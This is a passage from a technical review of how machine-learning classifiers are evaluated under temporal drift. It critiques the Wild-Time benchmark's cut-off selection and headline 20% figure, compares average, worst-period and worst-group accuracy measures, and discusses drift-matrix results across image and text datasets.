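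For arXiv, memorization cannot be the main explanation. The merged training set has about 1.85 million titles, and the usual 6,000 updates would draw only 384,000. At most 19% of the test titles could have come up in training, most of them once. For memorization alone to raise the overall score by 6.2 points, the network would have had to be about 33 points more accurate on those titles. So the arXiv result is good evidence that the later titles are learnable and that the network trained on the past lacked something specific to the later years.

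The overlap would be easy to avoid. Wild-Time already sets aside 10% of every year, including the later ones, and a network trained on the other 90% could be scored on that portion. For a clean control, the later satellite images would also have to be divided by place. Otherwise the training set may include other pictures of the sites in the held-out 10%, and a network could do well by recognising the site.

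### Two datasets that failed the selection

Yao and colleagues also prepared two datasets that they left out of the benchmark because neither met their criteria. In Drug-BA, a network predicts how strongly a candidate drug binds to a target protein. The output is a number, so the score is the correlation between predicted and measured strength, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no linear relation. A network trained on data from 2013 to 2016 scored 0.357 on the next four years, while one trained on all periods scored 0.724. Most of the loss appeared immediately, in 2017, and they excluded the dataset because the change was not gradual.

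The overlap problem could affect the 0.724 figure even more than the HuffPost score. With the usual settings, the network would have gone through the merged data about seven times. Still, new proteins and new classes of compounds keep appearing in this field, so a large, sudden drop in performance is plausible.

The task in the Precipitation dataset is to predict one of nine levels of rain or snow from 123 weather measurements. The training data covered seven months from autumn 2018 to spring 2019, and the test data covered the following months through August. A network trained on the past was right 46.08% of the time, compared with 47.56% for one trained on all periods. Memorization can't have inflated the second figure much, because training used fewer than a tenth of the available examples. Yao and colleagues saw no clear loss in accuracy and dropped the dataset.

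Precipitation is arguably the more instructive of the two. Summer weather differs from winter weather, so the inputs must have shifted, yet training on all periods gained only about 1.5 points. As the theory suggests, a change in inputs reduces accuracy only slightly if the old relation between inputs and labels still holds and the network learned it well enough. A benchmark that accepts only datasets with a clear loss will exclude such cases, however common they are.

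Excluding Precipitation, where the drop was not substantial, raised Wild-Time's average gap. Excluding Drug-BA, where the drop was not gradual, lowered the average because it removed the largest loss Yao and colleagues had found. They acknowledge that some sudden shifts remain in the benchmark and that they had no good way to identify the causes.

### Choosing the date with the largest drop

Yao and colleagues considered cut-off dates with 40% to 80% of the data before them and chose the one that gave the largest gap, so their choice could only enlarge the reported figure.

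The choice of cut-off can change the reported gap even when the data and the rate of decline stay the same. Suppose a dataset covers ten years and accuracy falls by one point for each year past the cut-off. With a cut-off after year 4, the six later years lose 1 to 6 points, and the average gap is 3.5 points. With a cut-off after year 8, the two later years lose 1 and 2 points, and the average gap is only 1.5 points.

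The rule picked a date near the earliest permitted one only on Yearbook, where 45% of the portraits fall before the cut-off. The share is 55% for arXiv, 62% for HuffPost and 70% for the satellite images. The rule would pick the earliest date every time if accuracy always declined steadily, but moving the date also changes the amount of training data, which affects in-distribution accuracy too, and some years probably bring more change than others.

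The number of permitted split dates also varied. Judging by the number of examples, HuffPost had only two, the ends of 2014 and 2015, so the selection could do little more than pick the worse one. Yearbook had nearly thirty, and its results are noisy, so the date with the largest gap is probably one where training also happened to go badly. New training runs at the chosen date would remove that luck, but it is unclear from the description of the procedure whether the published scores come from new runs.

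The published results cover only the selected cut-off date, so we don't know how much smaller the gaps would be at a typical date. Anyone with the computing time can find out, because the code that Yao and colleagues released has the cut-off as a setting. The code also still includes Drug-BA.

### The 20% figure

In the abstract of Wild-Time, Yao and colleagues report an average performance drop of 20% from in-distribution to out-of-distribution data "across all settings", but their table of results gives a smaller figure for ERM. On the two remaining tasks, both using hospital data, accuracy on readmission fell by 11.67 points, from 73.00% to 61.33%, and the score for predicting death in hospital fell by 18.00, from 90.89 to 72.89. The latter score is the area under the ROC curve, the chance in percent that the network ranks a random patient who died above a random one who survived. The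 gaps on all six tasks average 11.5 points, or 14.6% when each is taken as a share of its in-distribution score.

Other readings of the sentence do not give 20% either:

- With the worst later period in place of the average, ERM's mean loss is 17.7 points, or 22.3% in relative terms.
- Averaged over all the methods in the benchmark, the gap is 17.0 points on Yearbook, 3.0 on the satellite images, 11.7 on readmission and 19.3 on hospital deaths. Every one of these is below 20, and the satellite figure is far below.
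- Stream evaluation may have contributed to the number, but the appendix presents those results as curves of future accuracy, with no in-distribution scores to subtract from.

The paper's history suggests an explanation. In a workshop version, Yao and colleagues reported a 21% drop for nine methods on seven datasets. A later conference abstract gives 20% for thirteen methods, still on seven datasets, and mentions drug discovery among the applications. The final benchmark has five datasets, none of them for drug discovery, but the paper still gives the 20% figure.

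The 20% is most likely left over from a version that included Drug-BA, though the published numbers do not reproduce it exactly. Drug-BA's correlation fell by 51% in relative terms, if the score with training on all periods is used in place of the missing in-distribution score. Averaging that loss with ERM's six gives 19.7%, close to the 20%. But the seven datasets presumably included Precipitation as well, and adding its loss of about 3% lowers the mean to 17.7%. The scores on the other datasets may also have changed between versions.

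The difference matters when quoting the figure, especially because readers may take "20%" to mean 20 percentage points. No ERM gap in the final benchmark is that large. For the four text and image datasets alone, the mean gap is 9.8 points, or 12.9% in relative terms.

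## Average and worst-case measures of future accuracy

Testing a classifier on later data gives one score per period, and a benchmark usually reduces these scores to one or two figures. Most of the gaps above are based on the average. An average of 80% over four years could mean 80% every year, or 90% in three years and 50% in the fourth. The second pattern may be much worse for a system that screens patients.

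### Formulas and a worked example

Yao and colleagues report an average and a worst-period figure. Let R_t be the accuracy in period t. For a fixed split with m later periods,

Average = (1/m) Σ_t R_t

Worst = min_t R_t

For stream evaluation, let R_ij be the accuracy in period j of a network whose latest update used period i. With N rounds and a look-ahead of K periods,

Stream average = (1/(N·K)) Σ_i Σ_j R_ij

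Stream worst = (1/N) Σ_i min_j R_ij

where j runs from i + 1 to i + K. The last figure is a mean of minima, since it takes the lowest score in each round and then averages over rounds. (The published formula divides by the total number of periods, T, instead of N. The last K periods have no full look-ahead, however, and the appendix describes T − K rounds.)

The invented scores below cover seven years with a look-ahead of two. A fixed split after year 4 uses only the fourth row. Stream evaluation uses every score except the 76 for year 7 in that row.

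| Latest training year | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 76 | | | | |
| 2 | | 82 | 66 | | | |
| 3 | | | 70 | 82 | | |
| 4 | | | | 84 | 80 | 76 |
| 5 | | | | | 83 | 79 |

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (84 + 80 + 76) / 3 | 80.0 |
| Worst | lowest of 84, 80, 76 | 76.0 |
| Stream average | 782 / 10 | 78.2 |
| Stream worst | (76 + 66 + 70 + 80 + 79) / 5 | 74.2 |

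The fixed split never tests on year 4, the hardest year, because it uses that year for training. Stream evaluation does test on year 4, but its "worst" figure of 74.2 is well above the lowest single score of 66, which can be found only in the full table. Stream evaluation also gives the years unequal weight, because years 3 to 6 each contribute two scores and years 2 and 7 contribute only one. With a look-ahead of one period, the average and worst figures are the same.

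### How far the two measures differ

Under the fixed split, ERM's two figures are close together on text and far apart on images.

| Dataset | Later years | Average (%) | Worst year (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 43 | 79.50 | 63.09 | 16.41 |
| FMoW-Time | 5 | 54.07 | 46.00 | 8.07 |
| HuffPost | 3 | 70.42 | 68.71 | 1.71 |
| arXiv | 6 | 45.94 | 44.09 | 1.85 |

The choice of measure changes which datasets seem to drift most. The satellite images have the smallest average gap of the four datasets, at 4.0 points, but their worst-year gap is 12.1 points, the second largest, ahead of HuffPost (10.7) and arXiv (9.7).

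That comparison slightly favors the training years, because it sets their average against the worst later year. Some years would be harder than others even without drift. It would be fairer to compare the worst later year with the worst training year, but Yao and colleagues give only averages for the training years.

A low worst year can also come from different patterns over time. On the satellite images, accuracy declines steadily enough that a longer test would probably find an even lower minimum. On Yearbook, accuracy fluctuates. The worst year falls in a bad stretch in the middle of the test period, and the networks did better on portraits from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s.

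### Different measures, different winners

Yao and colleagues compared empirical risk minimization (ERM) with a dozen other training methods. These include elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which fine-tunes a model while penalizing changes to important parameters, and Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of examples. On all four text and image datasets, the method with the highest average accuracy differs from the one with the highest accuracy in its worst year.

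| Dataset | Best on average (%) | Best in the worst year (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | Weight averaging 84.25 (fine-tuning 81.98) | Fine-tuning 69.62 (weight averaging 67.90) |
| FMoW-Time | ERM 54.07 (weight averaging 54.06) | Weight averaging 46.01 (ERM 46.00) |
| HuffPost | Mixup 71.18 (weight averaging 70.98) | Weight averaging 69.52 (mixup 68.89) |
| arXiv | EWC 50.40 (fine-tuning 50.31) | Fine-tuning 48.19 (EWC 48.18) |

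The changes on FMoW-Time and arXiv involve margins of 0.01 to 0.09 points, which are effectively ties. The margins for the other two need to be compared with the spread over seeds. If two methods have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ over three seeds each, the standard error of the difference between their means is √((s₁² + s₂²)/3).

On Yearbook, weight averaging leads by 2.27 points on average (standard error 2.0), while fine-tuning leads by 1.72 points in the worst year (standard error 3.2). Given these standard errors, both leads could be due to chance.

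On HuffPost, mixup leads on average accuracy by 0.20 points with a standard error of 0.7, which is too small a lead to distinguish from noise. Weight averaging leads in the worst year by 0.63 points with a standard error of 0.23. That lead is about 2.8 standard errors, but a conventional 95% test requires nearly 4 with so few seeds, and this is one of many pairs that a reader could have picked. Mixup ranks first on average but fifth in the worst year. Its first place also depends on which variants are counted, since a version of invariant risk minimisation (IRM) that appears only in a side comparison averaged 71.69%.

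Choosing between average and worst-case accuracy can change which method ranks first, but these results are not enough to establish that it did here. Someone choosing a method from this table would do better to treat the top methods as tied.

### Why noise lowers a minimum

Random errors in the period scores tend to cancel in an average. In a minimum they don't, because the lowest score is usually a period that was both hard and unlucky. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is p in each of m periods and every period has n test items. The expected minimum is then approximately

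p − c_m √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error of one period's score. The factor c_m is the expected value of the largest of m draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 0.85 for 3 draws, 1.54 for 10 and 2.16 for 40. If the true accuracy is 80% in every period, the expected worst-period accuracy is as follows.

| Periods | 250 items each | 2,500 items each | 25,000 items each |
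|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77.9% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| 10 | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.6% |
| 40 | 74.5% | 78.3% | 79.5% |

With ten periods of 250 items each, the worst period appears to be almost 4 points below average, even though all the periods are equally hard. The expected average is exactly 80% in every cell.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the difference between average and worst-year accuracy in Wild-Time could be noise. Yearbook has a little under 500 portraits per later year, so a single year's score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the lowest of 43 such scores would fall about 4 points below the average by chance. ERM's actual difference was 16.4 points, so most of it is real. Chance would account for about 0.7 points on the satellite images, 0.5 on HuffPost and 0.2 on arXiv. These estimates are close to upper limits, because when some years really are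 harder, only those few are likely to have the lowest score.

Random seeds add to the bias because each trained network can have a different worst year. Averaging the three networks' worst-year scores gives a figure at or below the one obtained by averaging the networks' scores for each year and then taking the lowest. The worst-year score also tends to vary more from seed to seed than the average across years. On the satellite images, its standard deviation was larger for 10 of the 13 methods.

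### Period length and unequal periods

Splitting the same test data into shorter periods lowers the minimum because there are more scores and each is noisier. HuffPost's later headlines cover about 29 months, with roughly 840 headlines per month. If accuracy were scored by month, noise alone would put the worst period about 3 points below the average, compared with half a point when it is scored by year. Two worst-period figures are therefore comparable only if the periods are similar in number and size.

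Longer periods, by contrast, can hide a real collapse in accuracy. Shankar, Herman and Parameswaran (2022), in *Rethinking Streaming Machine Learning Evaluation*, trained a model on New York taxi rides from January 2020 to predict whether a passenger would tip more than 10% of the fare, then scored it from February onwards. Accuracy dropped sharply in mid-March, around the start of the pandemic. Daily and seven-day scores showed the drop clearly, but accuracy over all rides since February barely moved. Shankar and colleagues recommend using several window lengths at once. They also recommend tracking the share of each class, because the share of passengers who tipped more than 10% fell at the same time, which may explain part of the loss.

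Weighting periods equally in the average is reasonable if each past year stands in for some unknown future year, but it makes small periods count as much as large ones. In HuffPost, the truncated year 2018 supplies 16% of the later headlines but gets a third of the weight in the average.

Average accuracy on satellite images depends on how the years are weighted. *WILDS* reports 53.0% accuracy over all its later test images, which come from 2016 and 2017, and 48.1% for 2017 alone. Since 15,959 of the 22,108 images are from 2016, accuracy that year must have been about 54.9%. Weighting the two years equally would lower the average from 53.0% to 51.5%.

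This calculation may also explain why ERM's satellite scores on Wild-Time's leaderboard, 51.99% on average and 48.79% in the worst year, differ from those in the paper by Yao and colleagues. If the leaderboard's test covered only two years, the accuracies for those years would be 55.2% and 48.8%, close to the 54.9% and 48.1% from WILDS. One passage in the paper describes a test on 2016 and 2017 alone, and the leaderboard probably used that shorter test.

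### Worst period and worst group

A group is a set of examples that share something other than their date, such as a world region. Overall accuracy can stay steady from year to year while accuracy on one group falls sharply. In this invented example, 90% of each year's images come from a large region and 10% from a small one.

| Year | Large region (%) | Small region (%) | All images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
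| 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 81 | 71 | 80 |
| 3 | 82 | 62 | 80 |

Average future accuracy and worst-period accuracy are both 80%, even though accuracy in the small region is only 62% in the final year. Worst-group accuracy over the three years is lower, at 71%. Worst-group accuracy can also miss a problem that worst-period accuracy detects. If both regions scored 80%, 50% and 80%, worst-period accuracy would be 50%, but worst-group accuracy would be 70% because each region would average 70% over the three years.

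Results on FMoW-WILDS, the version of the satellite task that combines changes in time and region, resemble the pattern in the table. *WILDS* trained networks with ERM on images from before 2013, then tested them on new places with images from before 2013 and from 2016 onwards. From the earlier to the later test images, overall accuracy fell from 59.7% to 53.0%, while worst-region accuracy fell from 58.3% to 32.3%. The scores by region are averages over three seeds.

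| Region | Before 2013 (%) | 2016 onwards (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 58.9 | 55.4 | −3.5 |
| Europe | 58.4 | 55.6 | −2.8 |
| Africa | 69.1 | 32.3 | −36.8 |
| Americas | 61.4 | 55.7 | −5.7 |
| Oceania | 69.9 | 59.1 | −10.8 |

Before the cut-off, Africa had the second-highest accuracy of the five regions. The fall of 26.0 points in worst-region accuracy therefore compares Europe or Asia before with Africa afterwards, and understates what happened in Africa by almost 11 points. (The earlier worst-region figure is 58.3% although Europe's average is 58.4%, because the lowest region evidently differed between seeds.)

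Average accuracy depends on whether each image or each region counts equally. If each region counts equally, the average falls from 63.5% to 51.6%, a loss of 11.9 points, compared with 6.7 points if each image does. The gap arises because Africa and Oceania lost the most accuracy but have too few images to affect the overall score much. Papers differ in which averages they report. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) reports accuracy over all images and an equal-weight average over regions that excludes images labelled "Other". *Improving Baselines in the Wild* reports total accuracy and accuracy in the worst region.

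A shortage of training images can't fully explain why accuracy fell so far in Africa, since Oceania had even fewer and its accuracy held up much better. *WILDS* suggests that infrastructure in Africa may be more distinctive and may have changed more over the period. Africa's mix of land uses also differs, with many more single homes and fewer recreational facilities than other regions. *WILDS* found no similarly large change in the mix over time, but its comparison appears to pool all regions, so it could have missed a change within Africa.

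A second set of networks, trained on the same number of images but with half from 2013 or later, had a worst-region accuracy of 48.6% on the later images, up from 32.3%. This 16.3-point gain suggests that much of the loss came from the shift rather than from harder images. Africa was also generally the worst region for the networks that *Accuracy on the Line* tested.

The original networks have an accuracy of 48.1% in the worst year and 32.3% in the worst region. Taking the minimum over every combination of region and year would account for both, but it would be very noisy because the full dataset's 16 years and five regions make 80 combinations, many with few examples.

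### Estimating the accuracy of the worst group

The lowest score across groups is biased just as the lowest score across periods is, and it tends to fall as the number of groups grows, even if all the groups are equally hard. The number of groups can also affect comparisons between methods. In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) built image datasets with up to 400 groups each by redrawing photographs in different artistic styles, and found that the rankings of training methods changed as group diversity increased.

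Medical statisticians often face this problem when they look for the patients a drug helps least. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, a 2026 paper, simulated a drug that had no effect in one subgroup. The usual estimate for that subgroup, chosen in advance, was unbiased, and its 95% intervals contained the true value 95% of the time. When the same method was applied to whichever subgroup looked worst in the data, it underestimated the drug's benefit by 0.29 on a logarithmic scale, and its intervals contained the true value only 81% of the time.

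Shrinkage reduces this error by pulling each subgroup's estimate towards the overall result. In the simulation, one version cut the bias to 0.11 and raised coverage to 91%. It also identified the right subgroup in 63% of runs, up from 51%. However, it made the estimate slightly too favourable for the subgroup in which the drug had no effect.

A simple version for accuracy multiplies each period's distance from the mean by

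B = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ² is the variance of the true accuracies and σ² is the sampling variance of one score. Suppose the scores average 80% with a variance of 25, and each rests on 250 items, so that σ² is about 6.4. Then τ² is about 18.6 and B is 0.74, and a worst score of 70% becomes 72.6%. If accuracy is steadily declining, though, the common mean is the wrong target, and it would be better to shrink towards a fitted trend.

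The bias is larger when an algorithm also searches for the subgroup. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) compared three search methods in simulations. Without correction, they overstated the hazard ratio in the harmed subgroup by 57% to 63%, compared with 5% to 13% for an analysis of the true subgroup. Correcting for the search removed most of the excess. A cruder remedy is to find the worst group on half of the test data and measure its accuracy on the other half. This estimate is unbiased for the chosen group, but if a different group is actually the worst, that group's accuracy is even lower.

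Small groups also need suitable confidence intervals. The textbook (Wald) interval estimates uncertainty from the observed accuracy, so a classifier that gets 20 out of 20 examples right has an interval of zero width at 100%. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which proposes a Bayesian test instead, the Wald interval understates uncertainty in small subgroups and can produce false alarms. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, runs from about 84% to 100% in this example. Both *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for comparing subgroups, and *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) use the Wilson interval for accuracy.

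The clinical study also applies a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each comparison as the number of comparisons grows. With 43 yearbook years of about 500 portraits each, the correction would widen the margin of error around each score from 3.5 points to almost 6.

Many researchers exclude small groups. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) requires 100 examples per group in its audit of a comment classifier. *Chaos Is a LADDER* calls the raw minimum "extremely brittle" for wildlife cameras, some of which supply only a handful of photographs, so it averages over locations with at least 50. *WILDS* instead merged several small identity groups in a set of online comments so that each had at least 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic examples. These rules make the figure more stable, but they may remove or dilute the group that does worst.

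The definition of the groups also matters. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), methods that train with group labels raised worst-group accuracy with some groupings and lowered it with others.

### Choosing a measure

The average is the natural choice if all errors are about equally harmful and the system will run in both good and bad periods. It should weight each period by expected use. For example, a news site that publishes twice as many headlines in an election year has reason to count that year double.

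Worst-period accuracy suits systems for which one bad year is unacceptable, but accuracy can still fall below it in a future period. If the periods after training were interchangeable, accuracy in the next one would be lower than in all m tested so far with probability 1/(m + 1). After HuffPost's three test years, that probability is one in four, and it is higher if drift is reducing accuracy. The measure also ignores every period except the worst. It ranks a classifier that scores 72% in all of five years above one that scores 90% in four and 70% in the fifth, though few users would prefer the first.

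The main argument for measuring worst-group accuracy is fairness. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) connects the measure to the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which judges an arrangement by how well the worst-off group does. The principle applies less naturally to time periods, since the same people often live through both good and bad years.

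However, a classifier can score low on a group without treating it unfairly. As *WILDS* points out for toxic comments, people may disagree more about the labels for some groups than for others, and no classifier can be very accurate on labels that people can't agree on. One useful check is to estimate how accurate a classifier could be with plenty of recent training data from the group.

A low quantile is a compromise between the average and the minimum. The 10th percentile is the score that 90% of periods or groups reach or exceed. For product reviews, *WILDS* uses the 10th percentile of accuracy per reviewer, which was 53.8% for ERM when average accuracy was 71.9%. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) uses a quantile as the training objective, aiming for low error on a new domain with a chosen probability rather than on every possible domain.

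Noise also lowers a low quantile, but this bias does not keep growing as periods are added. If all of Yearbook's later years were equally hard, the 10th percentile would fall about 2.3 points below the average by chance, compared with 4 for the minimum. With only three test years, as in HuffPost, the 10th percentile is nearly the same as the minimum.

A tail average includes the scores below a quantile, so it reflects how bad they are, which the quantile alone does not. Mussard and colleagues proposed a measure based on the M lowest-scoring groups and found that tuning networks with it improved final worst-group accuracy when there were many groups.

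Li and colleagues avoid fixed groups altogether. They choose attributes Z, such as age and race, and a minimum share α. A subpopulation Q counts if the whole population can be written as P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′, with a at least α and Q′ standing for everyone else. Let μ(Z) be the expected loss for examples with attributes Z. The worst average loss over all such subpopulations is then

W_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(1 − t) dt

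where q(u) is the u-quantile of μ(Z). In words, W_α is the average of μ(Z) over the worst share α of the data, a quantity that finance calls conditional value at risk.

In year 3 of the two-region example, the error is 38% for the small region and 18% for the large one. With region as Z, W_α is 38% for α = 0.1, 28% for α = 0.2 and the overall 20% for α = 1. One can also set a maximum acceptable error, such as 25%, and solve for α. The answer here is about 0.29, so every mixture of the two regions that makes up at least 29% of the images has an error of 25% or less. Li and colleagues call this threshold a certificate of robustness.

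With many attributes, μ(Z) has to be estimated from the losses on individual examples. Li and colleagues train a model on part of the test data to predict the loss from Z, average the highest predicted losses on the rest, and correct for the model's errors. The result still depends on the choice of Z. If Z included only region, W_α would miss a year in which accuracy fell equally in all regions, and if Z included only the year, it would miss the low accuracy in Africa.

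## Repeated tests at growing distance from the training period

A test with one cut-off date measures the loss of accuracy after that date, but the date may have been unusual. Researchers move the cut-off through the dataset to see how the loss changes with distance from the training period. Holzinger and Colletti arrange the resulting scores in a table they call a temporal drift matrix.

### The drift matrix and its scores

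Each row of the matrix belongs to one training cut-off and each column to one test period. The entry M_ij is the score on period j of a network trained on all periods up to and including i. Holzinger and Colletti set aside 30% of every period and train on the rest. For periods that a network has trained on, they test on the 30%. For later periods, they test on every example. Three numbers summarize the matrix:

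In-distribution score = mean of M_ii over all i

Future score = mean of M_ij over all pairs with j > i

Decay = in-distribution score − future score

For error measures, they reverse the subtraction so that a positive decay always means a loss.

Decay resembles the gap from a fixed split, but it can be positive even without drift. In this invented example, a network's accuracy depends only on how much data it has trained on and is the same in every test period.

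| Trained up to | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Period 2 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Period 3 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The in-distribution score is (60 + 80 + 90) / 3 = 76.7, and the future score is (60 + 60 + 80) / 3 = 66.7. No row declines, but the decay is 10 points because the weakest network supplies one of the three in-distribution scores and two of the three future scores.

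The same imbalance affects the yearbook portraits. Their matrix has 104 yearly periods starting in 1905. Cut-offs before 1930, when portraits are scarce, account for less than a quarter of the in-distribution scores but more than a third of the future scores. The held-out scores for 1905 are all multiples of 10%, which fits an average over five seeds on a test set of two portraits, so the 1905 networks probably trained on about five portraits. Their average scores on later years were all between 44.7% and 50.7%, no better than guessing.

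Holzinger and Colletti also plot "forgetting curves", which average the scores at each distance from the cut-off. On the portraits, every curve eventually falls to about 50%. But only the 24 earliest cut-offs have a test period 80 steps ahead, so the far end of each curve comes from networks trained on little data. Comparing scores within one row avoids this problem because every score in a row comes from the same training set.

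### Results on portraits, reviews and scientific papers

Holzinger and Colletti built matrices for three datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Periods | Models | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | Sex label from portrait | 104 years, 1905–2013 | 21 | 5 |
| Amazon Reviews | Star rating from text | 20 half-years, 2014–2023 | 19 | 3 |
| arXiv | Subjects from title and abstract | 26 years, 2000–2025 | 20 | 3 |

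For the portraits, Holzinger and Colletti trained four families of network from scratch, each in three sizes. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) receives the image as a list of pixels, with no information about which pixels are neighbors. Convolutional networks (CNNs) detect small local patterns anywhere in the image, and residual networks are CNNs with shortcuts between layers. Vision transformers split the image into patches and learn which patches to relate. The other nine models are pretrained image encoders, such as CLIP and DINOv3. For these, they left the pretrained parameters unchanged (frozen) and trained only a final classification layer.

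The table shows eight of the 21 models. The in-distribution figures are sums of rounded numbers, so they may be off by 0.1. The last column is the decay divided by the model's in-distribution lead over random guessing, which would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | In-distribution (%) | Future (%) | Decay (points) | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large CNN | 92.7 | 79.0 | 13.7 | 32% |
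| Medium CNN | 92.3 | 78.4 | 13.9 | 33% |
| Small CNN | 87.0 | 74.7 | 12.3 | 33% |
| Medium MLP | 85.7 | 73.0 | 12.7 | 36% |
| ConvNeXt, frozen | 79.8 | 70.6 | 9.2 | 31% |
| CLIP, frozen | 73.2 | 64.1 | 9.1 | 39% |
| Small MLP | 69.4 | 62.3 | 7.1 | 37% |
| DINOv3, frozen | 65.8 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 50% |

The frozen encoders lost between 7.9 and 10.4 points. The small MLP lost the least of any model, and the larger CNNs and the large residual network lost the most.

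The Amazon task is to predict a review's star rating, and it is scored by error, so lower is better. Holzinger and Colletti computed the mean squared error separately for each star rating and averaged the results, so that the many five-star reviews would not dominate. All the networks they trained on this task use features from RoBERTa, a frozen pretrained language model, and differ in how they combine those features. Recurrent networks, which read a review word by word, had some of the lowest in-distribution errors, down to about 0.68, but also the largest decays, up to 0.128. Networks that average the word features started at about 0.76 and decayed by 0.075 to 0.089. DeBERTa-v3, a frozen encoder, had the smallest decay, 0.043.

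On arXiv, a paper can belong to several of seven subjects. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), averaged over subjects. Most models scored 97% to 98% in distribution and lost about 3 points, which roughly doubled the share of pairs of papers ranked in the wrong order, from about 2.5% to 5%. Two frozen encoders did worse. ELECTRA lost 7.3 points, and DeBERTa-v3, the steadiest model on reviews, lost 6.5.

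### Whether accurate models are less robust

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the models that fit their training period best degrade fastest. In their account, a network with strong built-in assumptions, such as a CNN, learns the cues that best separate the classes in the training years, and those cues are the first to stop working. They say that in-distribution accuracy does not predict temporal robustness, and advise against choosing a model by that measure alone.

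If robustness means a small decay, their portrait results mostly support this. But someone choosing a classifier usually cares more about its future accuracy, and the models rank in almost the same order on future accuracy as on in-distribution accuracy. The order is identical for the 14 models with the highest in-distribution accuracy. Across all 21 models, each extra point of in-distribution accuracy came with about 0.77 points more future accuracy. The large CNN lost almost twice as much accuracy as the small MLP but was still nearly 17 points more accurate on future years.

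The small MLP also had less room to fall because it started closer to chance, which is 50% for two classes. A model that starts at 69% can lose only 19 points before it reaches chance, while one that starts at 93% can lose 43. The CNNs and residual networks lost 32% to 35% of their margin above chance, the small MLP 37%, and the frozen encoders 31% to 50%. By this measure, most of the frozen encoders lost more than the CNNs.

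The row for 1944 allows a fairer comparison, because by then most models had enough data to learn the task. On held-out portraits from 1944, the small CNN's accuracy was 95.0% and frozen CLIP's was 94.3%. On later years, the CNN averaged 79.1% and CLIP 69.9%. As a group, the frozen encoders lost 21.4 points at this cut-off, while the CNNs lost 16.7. The frozen encoders' smaller overall decay therefore seems to be largely because the average includes cut-offs at which they had not learned much.

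The medium MLP is also a problem for the explanation based on built-in assumptions. It has no more spatial structure than the small MLP, yet its accuracy decays by 12.7 points, slightly more than that of the small CNN or the small residual network. How well a model had learned the task seems to matter more than its architecture. Holzinger and Colletti also mapped which pixels most affected each network's output. After they added training data from the 1950s and 1960s, the large CNN's output depended mainly on pixels around the eyes, while the large MLP's output was still sensitive to the whole frame. The maps are consistent with their account, but do not show whether cues around the eyes became less reliable.

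The Amazon reviews give the best support for the view that fitting the training period more closely can increase future error. Recurrent networks, which fit more closely, had an average future error of 1.101 when trained only on the first half of 2014, compared with 0.993 for networks that average word features. At later cut-offs the recurrent networks did better, with errors of 0.794 against 0.817 when trained up to early 2017 and 0.723 against 0.802 when trained up to early 2020. The 2014 networks had only half a year of training data, so overfitting could explain their result as well as drift could.

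Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge several limits. The model families are not matched in parameter count, and the smallest MLP, CNN and residual network each decayed less than the larger models in its family, so the effects of size and architecture are hard to separate. They ran no significance tests and warn that random seeds and training settings could change the finer rankings. The text tasks have few classes and use only a sample of the available data.

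The pretrained encoder RoBERTa dates from 2019, and freezing it does not remove what it learned from text written up to then. A classifier "trained up to 2008" therefore benefits from word features that reflect the following decade. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that this is why drift did so little damage on arXiv. A system built entirely from data available at the cut-off would probably show larger losses there.

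### When accuracy levels off or recovers

Accuracy does not always keep falling as test data gets further from the training period. Of the 21 portrait models trained up to 1978, 18 did better on average from 1979 to 2013 than on held-out portraits from 1978. CNNs gained 5.3 points and residual networks 1.4. Portraits from the late 1970s may have been harder to classify than those before and after. Yao and colleagues saw a similar recovery in the early 1990s with their 1970 cut-off. On HuffPost and arXiv, by contrast, their networks did best in the first test years.

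Small test sets can also produce apparent recoveries. Nineteen of the 21 models trained up to 2012 did better on 2013 than on 2012. The 2012 scores come from a held-out set of only 38 portraits. With a set that small, the measured accuracy of a model whose true accuracy is 90% has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points. All the models were tested on the same 38 portraits, so if those happened to be unusually hard, nearly every model would appear to improve in 2013.

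The CLEAR image stream is a better example of accuracy that stays level. *The CLEAR Benchmark* sorted 7.8 million Flickr photographs by upload date, from 2004 to 2014, and divided them into 11 equal parts. Ten of the parts have labels for ten subjects, including computers, cameras, dresses and cosplay, plus a background class. The researchers chose these subjects because their appearance changes over time. CLEAR-100 is a larger version with 100 classes.

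In *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (2025), Liu, Miller and colleagues trained networks with ERM on the first five labeled periods of CLEAR and tested them on the last five. They also ran ERM on four Wild-Time datasets. They used the same cut-off as Yao and colleagues for HuffPost, but different cut-offs for the other three. Some of their periods cover several years.

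| Dataset | Test periods | Next period (%) | Average (%) | Worst period (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR-10 | 5 | 80.83 | 81.20 | 80.83 |
| CLEAR-100 | 5 | 63.92 | 63.19 | 62.62 |
| Yearbook | 5 | 89.30 | 88.46 | 86.81 |
| HuffPost | 3 | 72.74 | 71.50 | 69.63 |
| arXiv | 7 | 57.49 | 52.38 | 49.28 |
| FMoW-Time | 3 | 72.43 | 59.76 | 49.85 |

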